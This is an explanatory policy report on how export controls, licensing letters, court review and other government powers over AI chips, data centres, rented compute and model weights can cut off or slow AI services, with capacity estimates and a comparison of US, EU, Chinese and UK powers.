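# Government restrictions on AI chips, data centres and model weights, and their effects on AI services in use

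## How an AI service depends on chips, data centres and model weights

Governments limit who may buy the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models, who may rent computing power, where companies may build data centres, how much electricity those centres may use, and who may hold or use a trained model. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In June 2026 its Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic took both offline worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

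Some of these measures immediately stop a service that people are using. Others leave it running but slow its growth, and users may notice nothing for months. How the service produces an answer to a user's question explains the difference.

### From a question to the power supply

Suppose a claims handler at a German insurer asks an AI assistant to summarise a long file. The handler sees only the application, a program with a text box. The firm that wrote the application may not have its own model. The application sends the text over the internet to a hosted model, which a provider runs on its own computers or a cloud company's, so users never have a copy of the model. Often the firm buys access to the model through a reseller. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*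 (2026).

A government can act at the application level by telling its own agencies, or the firms it regulates, to stop using a product. That order goes to the user or the application's maker. An order to the provider of the hosted model has a much wider effect, because it cuts off every application that relies on the model. The June 2026 directive went to Anthropic alone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, and that businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. An insurer in Germany, for example, would have seen an error message without having received any order.

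The provider runs a file of numbers called the model weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has a trillion of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the compressed file at about 500 gigabytes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which is small enough for a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. A government can therefore require the developer, or anyone else who stores a copy, to get a licence before sending the weights abroad, or forbid them to publish the weights. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and an order to the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are downloadable, as the National Law Review points out, so an order to the developer is far more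 effective for the American models.

To produce an answer, a computer loads the model's weights into the memory of AI chips. These chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government can order the designer, manufacturer or exporter not to sell or export chips above a certain performance. It can also bar cloud companies from renting them out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so an order about chips they already use would go to the companies that rent them out, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

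The chips are housed in a data centre, a building that provides electricity, cooling and network connections. Authorities can refuse permission to build one, or order the operator of an existing one to turn a customer away. International law recognises a state's jurisdiction over its territory and over its nationals, including companies working abroad, so a data centre in Frankfurt with an American operator can be subject to both German and American orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for compute. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share may be higher. Jurisdiction alone does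 not give a government control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

Finally, data centres need electricity. A regulator can refuse or delay a data centre's grid connection. Once the centre is operating, a grid operator can order the utility or the centre's operator to cut the centre's use of grid power for a time, which is called curtailment. The loads are large. According to Epoch AI, the data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even a provider with many sites cannot always shift the work elsewhere. Anthropic warned investors that its other infrastructure might not cover the loss of a large facility, the Greek news site Newsbeast reported in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

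### Why a provider needs compute every day

Training produces a model, and inference is running that model to answer users. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model.

Epoch AI describes inference in two stages. In "prefill", the chips process the whole question at once and store intermediate results in memory. In "decode", they generate the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each step they read the weights out of memory again. On a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, one reading of Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A single reading can serve many users, so providers answer requests in batches. For questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the time in milliseconds to complete a batch of *B* users is roughly

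$$t \approx \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B)$$

where the left-hand term is the time spent moving data and the right-hand term the time spent calculating. Up to 869 users, each additional user raises the rack's total output at little cost to the others. Beyond that the rack is calculating flat out. Total output stops rising, and every further user makes all the others wait longer. Long documents make this worse: with questions of 25,000 tokens the limit falls from 869 users to 130. Real racks also do less than the formula implies. After fitting it to benchmark runs, Epoch AI settled on about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, down from 640,000.

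A provider cannot compute answers ahead of time, because each one depends on a question that nobody has asked yet, so it has no stock of answers to sell during a shortage. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that, about $13 million a day, went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

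Providers have little spare capacity even without a restriction. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold. It calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because outsiders do not know how large the models behind the demand are. A November figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in capacity for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, at 4.6-fold a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand. The shortage had reached users by April, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

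### Supply restrictions and use restrictions

A supply restriction limits new chips, data centres or models, but not those already running. A use restriction stops or limits systems already running. The same chip can be subject to either. A government imposes a supply restriction if it forbids Nvidia to sell the chip to a cloud company, and a use restriction if it forbids the cloud company to rent out chips it already has.

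A hypothetical service illustrates the difference. Its chips can answer 1,000 requests a second, and its users send 800 a second at the busiest time on the day of the order. Demand triples every year, which is much slower than Epoch AI's tenfold figure. For simplicity, the example assumes that the service loses 5% of its chips a year to age and faults. Under the supply restriction, it can't buy any more chips, including replacements. Under the use restriction, it must stop running its model immediately because the government allows no wind-down period between announcing the restriction and requiring use to stop.

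| | Requests per second at peak | Answered under the supply restriction | Answered by this model under the use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 800 | 800 (100%) | 0 |
| Day 90 | about 1,050 | about 990 (94%) | 0 |
| Two years | 7,200 | about 900 (13%) | 0 |

If the supply of chips is cut off, users notice no change on day 1. By day 90, the service turns away about 6% of requests at the busiest time. Chips that were delivered before the order but not yet installed would delay this slightly. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. After two years, the service answers one request in eight. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from growth, since demand has risen by 6,400 requests a second while ageing has reduced capacity by only about 100. The service could still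 answer all its original users' requests if it gave them priority and they asked no more than before.

A real provider could serve more demand with the chips it has. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so it could in principle move chips from training to serving. A company that split its spending as Anthropic did in early 2026 could raise its serving capacity nearly fourfold this way, if all of its chips suited the work. That would cover about 14 months of growth if demand rose threefold a year, or seven months if it rose tenfold, but the company would give up its next model. It could also move everyday users to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to happen in a shortage anyway. Epoch AI says smaller models are improving fast enough that those users need not get worse answers than they do today.

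The use restriction stops all use of this one model on day 1 but leaves the chips and the data centre intact. How the service fares on day 90 depends on whether it has a fallback model (one it switches to when its usual model is unavailable) and whether the order covers that model too. If the order had included a 90-day wind-down period, the service would have run normally during that time, and its engineers could have tested a replacement. After two years, the service has either moved to another model or closed.

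An AI service can recover faster from a use restriction than from a supply restriction, because once the government lifts the use restriction, the provider can load the same weights onto the same chips. After a supply restriction ends, someone still has to order, deliver and install the hardware. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

### Measuring an interruption

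Availability is the share of time that people can use a service. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.76 hours a year. At 99% it can be down for 87.6 hours, more than three and a half days, and at 99.99% for about 53 minutes.

A government-ordered withdrawal can far exceed the downtime that an uptime target allows. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 order, was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July according to the National Law Review, or about 19 days (456 hours). A service with no other model would have used up 52 years of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% target, and its uptime for the year could have been at most 94.8%.

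Availability is a much less useful measure of the effects of a supply restriction. A service that is short of chips may have 100% availability because it responds in every minute of the year, yet still refuse a tenth of its requests or make customers wait hours for a usage limit to reset. The share of requests refused and the time users wait are better measures of a shortage.

### Which countries hold the compute and the models

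Most of this chain is within reach of the US and Chinese governments. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90%. The total was the same in an older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, with about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in the United States and 15% in China. The two Epoch AI counts use different data, so the lower total in the newer one is not evidence that other countries' share has grown.

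China's share is harder to estimate because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that smuggled chips, equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, made up roughly a third of China's total.

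Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Government orders to these five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's supply, including any they keep abroad. Planned construction would not change this concentration much. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) totals publicly disclosed plans for AI data centres at 48.5 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, of which the United States would have 73%, China 2.5 gigawatts and the United Kingdom 1.4 gigawatts. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since public information on Chinese projects is patchy.

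Model providers are concentrated in the same two countries, the United States and China. Stanford's AI Index counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country, the National Law Review reports. It names France's Mistral as the only company elsewhere that observers consistently place near the frontier. For a German insurer that wants to avoid American providers, the strongest alternative is therefore a Chinese open-weight model run on computers in Europe. The loss in quality may be modest, since the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The insurer would still need chips to run the model, and would most likely buy or rent Nvidia's.

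## The legal powers governments can use, and how fast they act

Anthropic switched off its two most advanced Claude models on 12 June 2026, the day it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. The Commerce Department had not published the letter or invited comments on it. Most other powers that governments could use to take a model offline are slower, and under several of them the provider gets a hearing or has a realistic chance of persuading a judge to suspend the order.

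### What US export law covers

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President and the Commerce Secretary control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is permission from BIS to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign place or person.

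Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, which includes advanced AI chips under the code 3A090. Unlisted items can need a licence too. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter generally needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knows that a factory in China will use the item to make advanced chips.

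US export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers and sells them to a firm in Thailand, the sale is a re-export and may need an American licence, even though no American took part. Foreign-made goods are also covered if at least 25% of their content is American, or 10% if they are going to a country under sanctions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

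The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods with no American content. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that it covers foreign goods made directly with certain American software, technology or factory equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer may therefore need permission from the US government.

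An export can also happen inside the United States. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. An American developer that gives a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of its model weights has probably made one, on the reading in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

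The law is much clearer about transfers of chips, servers or copies of the weights than about remote access, where a customer uses chips or a model over a network without receiving either. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) appeared. The June letter and a November 2026 rule on rented chips departed from that position. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

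### Letters, rules and licences

BIS can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get a licence for specified transactions. The company must stop those transactions until BIS grants the licence, so the requirement works as a ban as soon as the company learns of it. BIS's regulations give it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President.

Several of the provisions on these letters specify who may send them. For chips and supercomputers, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. The official may give it orally and follow up in writing within two working days, so a phone call can stop a shipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* sets the same procedure for notices about Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes.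 BIS's provision on military-intelligence uses names no official. Commerce cited it in its June letter, which the Secretary signed himself.

BIS does not have to publish these letters. In April 2025 it used one to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. According to the National Law Review, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, which announced a $5.5 billion charge, and the government published nothing when it reversed the decision in July. Commerce has usually aimed such letters at sales to particular foreign buyers and often followed them with public rules, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The June letter covered every foreign person, although the military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries. This is one reason lawyers dispute the letter's legal basis.

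BIS usually binds a whole industry by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which generally governs how US agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and then wait 30 days. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from these requirements, but it requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance and give reasons.

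BIS can therefore choose how much warning to give. According to Squire Patton Boggs, BIS's December 2024 chip rules took effect on 2 December, three days before they appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Companies had until the end of the month to comply with some parts. The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS posted it. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, and data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Comments close on 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so BIS would have four weeks to respond before existing customers could lose service.

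Some data centres may have had less warning than this suggests. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals. If BIS is right, some data centres had been breaking the law for three years without knowing it.

BIS's *Revocation or suspension of licenses* lets the bureau revise, suspend or revoke any licence it has granted, without notice, and order the return or unloading of goods already at sea. The holder need not have done anything wrong. BIS (2011) changed the wording to make clear that it could also revoke a licence for foreign-policy reasons. If BIS expects an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the company first. The order cuts the company off from American-controlled items for up to 180 days.

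The government can relax a rule just as informally. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put worldwide controls on advanced chips and the weights of advanced closed models. It left the text in force, so exporters depended on a promise that officials could have withdrawn in a day. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the controls in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

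### What a court can do about an export order

A company can first appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. BIS's rules don't allow appeals against the issuing of a regulation. An order stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

The courts offer little more, because the 2018 Act also exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review. Judges can still conduct *ultra vires* review, in which they ask only whether an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. The leading example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Commerce had concluded that a spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labour and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive American exports. The mill argued that the Act's provision on the list covers threats such as weapons and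 terrorism, and does not mention human rights.

The mill lost. It had to show that Commerce had violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the Act, and an ordinary misreading of the law would not have been enough. The judges repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They relied on a clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless another law forbids it, and added that courts owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

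The judges also doubted that they could review a breach of the department's own regulations. This is a serious problem for anyone challenging an is-informed letter, because the limits on who may sign one, and on which countries and uses it may cover, are mostly in the regulations. A claim that remote access is not an "export" is stronger in this respect, because the Act itself defines that word. But the judges gave no weight to the mill's argument that a bill in Congress showed Commerce lacked the power it was using, so the stalled Remote Access Security Act may not help challengers much either.

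The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation-technology company that used Claude, sued the government in Washington eleven days after the June letter. Fable 5 was back eight days later. Even a strong case would be unlikely to produce a ruling sooner than that. Challengers can separately bring constitutional claims, such as free speech claims, because courts generally assume that Congress has left them open unless a statute clearly bars them.

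Companies had more access to the courts before 2018. An earlier export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under an emergency law that does not mention court review. The D.C. Circuit (2010) therefore applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an agency's final decisions, and Commerce did not argue that any exception applied. Congress restored the exemption from this review in 2018, although ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, had called the earlier exemption unnecessary in 1991 and recommended repealing it.

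### Other American powers

A president needs a statute to support an executive order restricting models. The AI order of June 2026 cites no statute for its system of early government access to models, and describes that system as voluntary. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory version. Besides export law, three sets of powers could support orders about compute or models.

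The first is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency law that supported export controls until 2018. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the government can block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President signs and publishes an order, which can take effect the same day. According to Harvard Law Review, the Treasury already uses this power to prohibit certain cloud services to Russia, so the power can clearly cover some remote access.

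Unlike export law, IEEPA cannot be used to restrict "informational materials". In September 2020 a federal judge suspended a ban on new downloads of TikTok hours before it was due to start, partly because the ban probably broke this limit. A chatbot's written answers might well qualify as informational materials, and so might published weights, but chips would not. The government has also tried to narrow the procedural duties that apply to trade measures. In March 2025 the Secretary of State issued a notice classing trade controls as foreign affairs, which are exempt from advance notice and comment. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the courts would decide how much difference the notice made.

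Commerce's rules on foreign technology in communications networks, based on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order, also let it prohibit transactions involving technology from "foreign adversaries" such as China and Russia. Commerce normally sends the company an initial decision, allows 30 days for a reply and then publishes a final decision. In June 2024 it used the rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and allowed about 100 days before updates to existing users had to stop. Commerce could use the same procedure against a Chinese hosted model with American customers. Using it to stop an American company from serving foreigners would be hard to defend because the 2019 order was designed for imports, as Harvard Law Review notes. *Amendment, modification, or revocation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets Commerce amend or revoke a decision at any time.

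The Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept and fill defence orders before all others, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An order to a cloud company to run military work first could slow a public chatbot even if the order didn't mention it. The Act also lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used that power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. It's less clear that officials could force a developer to alter a model or supply one it doesn't offer, because Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The Act does not exempt agencies' orders from ordinary court review. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

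Ordinary court review can affect a government's action within weeks. The government's action against its own agencies' use of Anthropic's products included a supply-chain-risk designation under a defence procurement law. In March 2026, 27 days after the action began, a district court suspended parts of it.

### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a power specifically for AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties for those models.

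The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Withdrawal prevents further supply. Recall means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same meanings carry over to models, withdrawal resembles a supply restriction and recall is a use restriction. The Commission could tell a provider to disable a hosted model for European customers, but it couldn't disable copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

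Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request a measure, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any commitments it offers binding. The provider has at least 10 working days to respond before a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Article 93 does not require the request to be published. Because of the fine, the provider could probably challenge the request itself in the EU's courts, which can suspend a measure while they decide.

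China has an export power similar to the is-informed letter. Under its Export Control Law of 2020, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities notify the exporter of a risk to national security. The law covers goods, technology and services, including transfers by Chinese citizens and companies to foreign persons. The authorities can also impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, but they must announce them. A company refused a licence can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the result is final and the company cannot go to court.

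China's generative AI rules, which took effect in 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service in China if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked.

The United Kingdom has no statute written for general-purpose models. Under its export rules, officials can tell a company that it needs a licence to export an unlisted item because of a possible weapons use, and the company can seek ordinary judicial review. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block acquisitions of companies and assets, which could include a sale of model weights. They can freeze a deal with an interim order while they investigate, and challengers generally have 28 days to go to court. Ministers could not easily use either power to switch off an American chatbot for British users.

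### How the powers compare

The table shows the shortest normal route to a binding effect. "Limited review" means a court will intervene only over a plain breach of the statute or a constitutional claim.

| Power | Speed | Publicity | Court review | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | On notice, sometimes by phone | No duty to publish | Limited review | One company, and through it every customer |
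| US interim final rule | On publication or earlier; BIS may allow time | Federal Register | Limited review | Everyone handling the items, including abroad |
| US licence revocation | Immediate | No duty to publish | Limited review | The licence holder and its customers |
| IEEPA order | Same day | Federal Register | Ordinary review of agencies' actions | Dealings with a foreign interest, except informational materials |
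| US foreign-technology rules | Usually months | Final decision in the Federal Register | Ordinary review | Foreign adversaries' technology in the US |
| Defense Production Act | On receipt of an order | No general duty to publish orders | Ordinary review of agencies' actions | Companies under US jurisdiction |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Usually at least 10 working days | No duty to publish the request | EU courts, which can suspend a measure | General-purpose models on the EU market |
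| Chinese export notice | On notice | No general duty to publish | None for licence refusals | Exports from China and by Chinese companies |
| Chinese generative AI rules | After a chance to correct, or at once in serious cases | Varies | Possible in principle | Services to the public in China |
| UK export notice | On notice | No general duty to publish | Ordinary judicial review | Exports from the UK |
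| UK investment law | Interim order at once | Notice of final orders | Judicial review, usually within 28 days | Acquisitions of companies and assets |

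## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions did not cover chips that Chinese companies already owned or chips they rented abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the rented chips. From 17 February 2027, it could take computing capacity away from AI services already in use.

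### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies still use, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and the B300 about 54,000, according to the National Law Review (2026).

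TPP does not measure a chip's memory speed. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for serving users, because the chip must reread the model's weights at each step of an answer. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40% faster. A limit on TPP alone therefore hampers training more than serving.

### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, as ST&R's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with the H100's full TPP but slower links to other chips, so it needed no licence.

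A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also added limits on performance relative to a chip's size, because customers could otherwise have made up for weaker chips by buying more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's, which made it a poor chip for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was still good for serving users.

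BIS blocked the H20 in April 2025 with an is-informed letter. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge as a result, but eventually recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. The letter also covered any chip with comparable memory or link speeds. Unusually for BIS, this restricted the features that matter most for inference. The government reversed the block in July. H20s that had already reached China kept working, so a chatbot running on them would have kept its existing capacity but been unable to expand for three months.

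In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licences to sell China the H200 and similar chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the product (BIS, 2026). Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the maker shipped for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register text, and buyers had to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

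Few Chinese companies can count on getting H200s this way. Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China despite holding some licences. Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS returned those applications without a decision.

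### What the November 2026 rule covers

Chinese companies were also able to use chips they could not buy by renting time on them in data centres outside China. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that a data centre training models for Chinese companies might be serving a military purpose (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), but it set no general limit on rentals.

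That changed days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, but it denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week after BIS released the rule.

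**The threshold.** A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It takes 758 H100s to pass that figure:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them need up to about 530 kilowatts. Nvidia rates a complete server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers would draw up to about 970 kilowatts. Cooling might raise the total to 1.2 megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Because the limit is in TPP, more efficient chips reach it using less power. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, so the 334 needed to pass the threshold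 would draw up to about 330 kilowatts.

This is far too little computing power to train a leading model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that training or running one takes thousands of chips, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Serving users is more feasible. Four racks of 72 B200s total about 10.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If each rack produced 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, as Epoch AI estimates for a rack of recent Nvidia chips, the four could complete about 1,600 answers of 1,000 tokens every second. That would support a sizeable chatbot, but not one of China's most popular. Agents or long documents would use up the capacity much faster.

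The rule reaches further into everyday services than the bill BIS once lobbied for. The Remote Access Security Act would apply only to clusters large enough for frontier training and would leave out rentals for inference, according to ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*

**Covered companies** are those with headquarters in China, Macau or about two dozen other places under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. The rule also applies when a data centre's customer has no Chinese owner but trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. A Japanese company that rents chips in Johor to run an AI assistant for Chinese banks could therefore need to consider the threshold.

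Lawyers differ on whether the access limit applies to each company or to all covered companies together. The National Law Review quotes wording that refers to "companies", which suggests that ten small Chinese tenants count together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company and advises operators to track what they allocate to each corporate group. A cautious operator would add up the access it gives to all its covered tenants.

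Splitting chips between two data centres does not keep a tenant under the limit if the data centres are linked. BIS counts them as linked if they use a network to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chatbot provider with several sites normally sends each question to whichever site has spare capacity. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, but it might link their data centres by sharing traffic among them.

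Suppliers such as Nvidia or a server maker must find out who rents chips from their data-centre customers and who owns those tenants. If the data centre refuses to answer or doesn't know, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must also tell buyers that a later change of tenants may require a licence, and that whoever uses the chips in this way must apply for it.

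Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports these sales to BIS every month. Microsoft can therefore import chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one.

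The exemption does not cover renting those chips out. WilmerHale notes that the 12,000,000 TPP limit has no exception for data centres that American companies run. Like any other company, Microsoft would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

The rule has two large gaps. The first is that its text covers only data centres abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia. McGuire expects Chinese demand to move to the United States until Commerce closes this gap, and ChinaTalk expects Commerce to close it. The second is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos TikTok shows next. The chips must be used only for such systems, and a system that generates text or images does not qualify, but BIS has to check compliance from a distance. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites that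 ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. The exception's duration is also unclear. Katten notes that the rule's introduction gives operators serving such systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the binding text exempts them.

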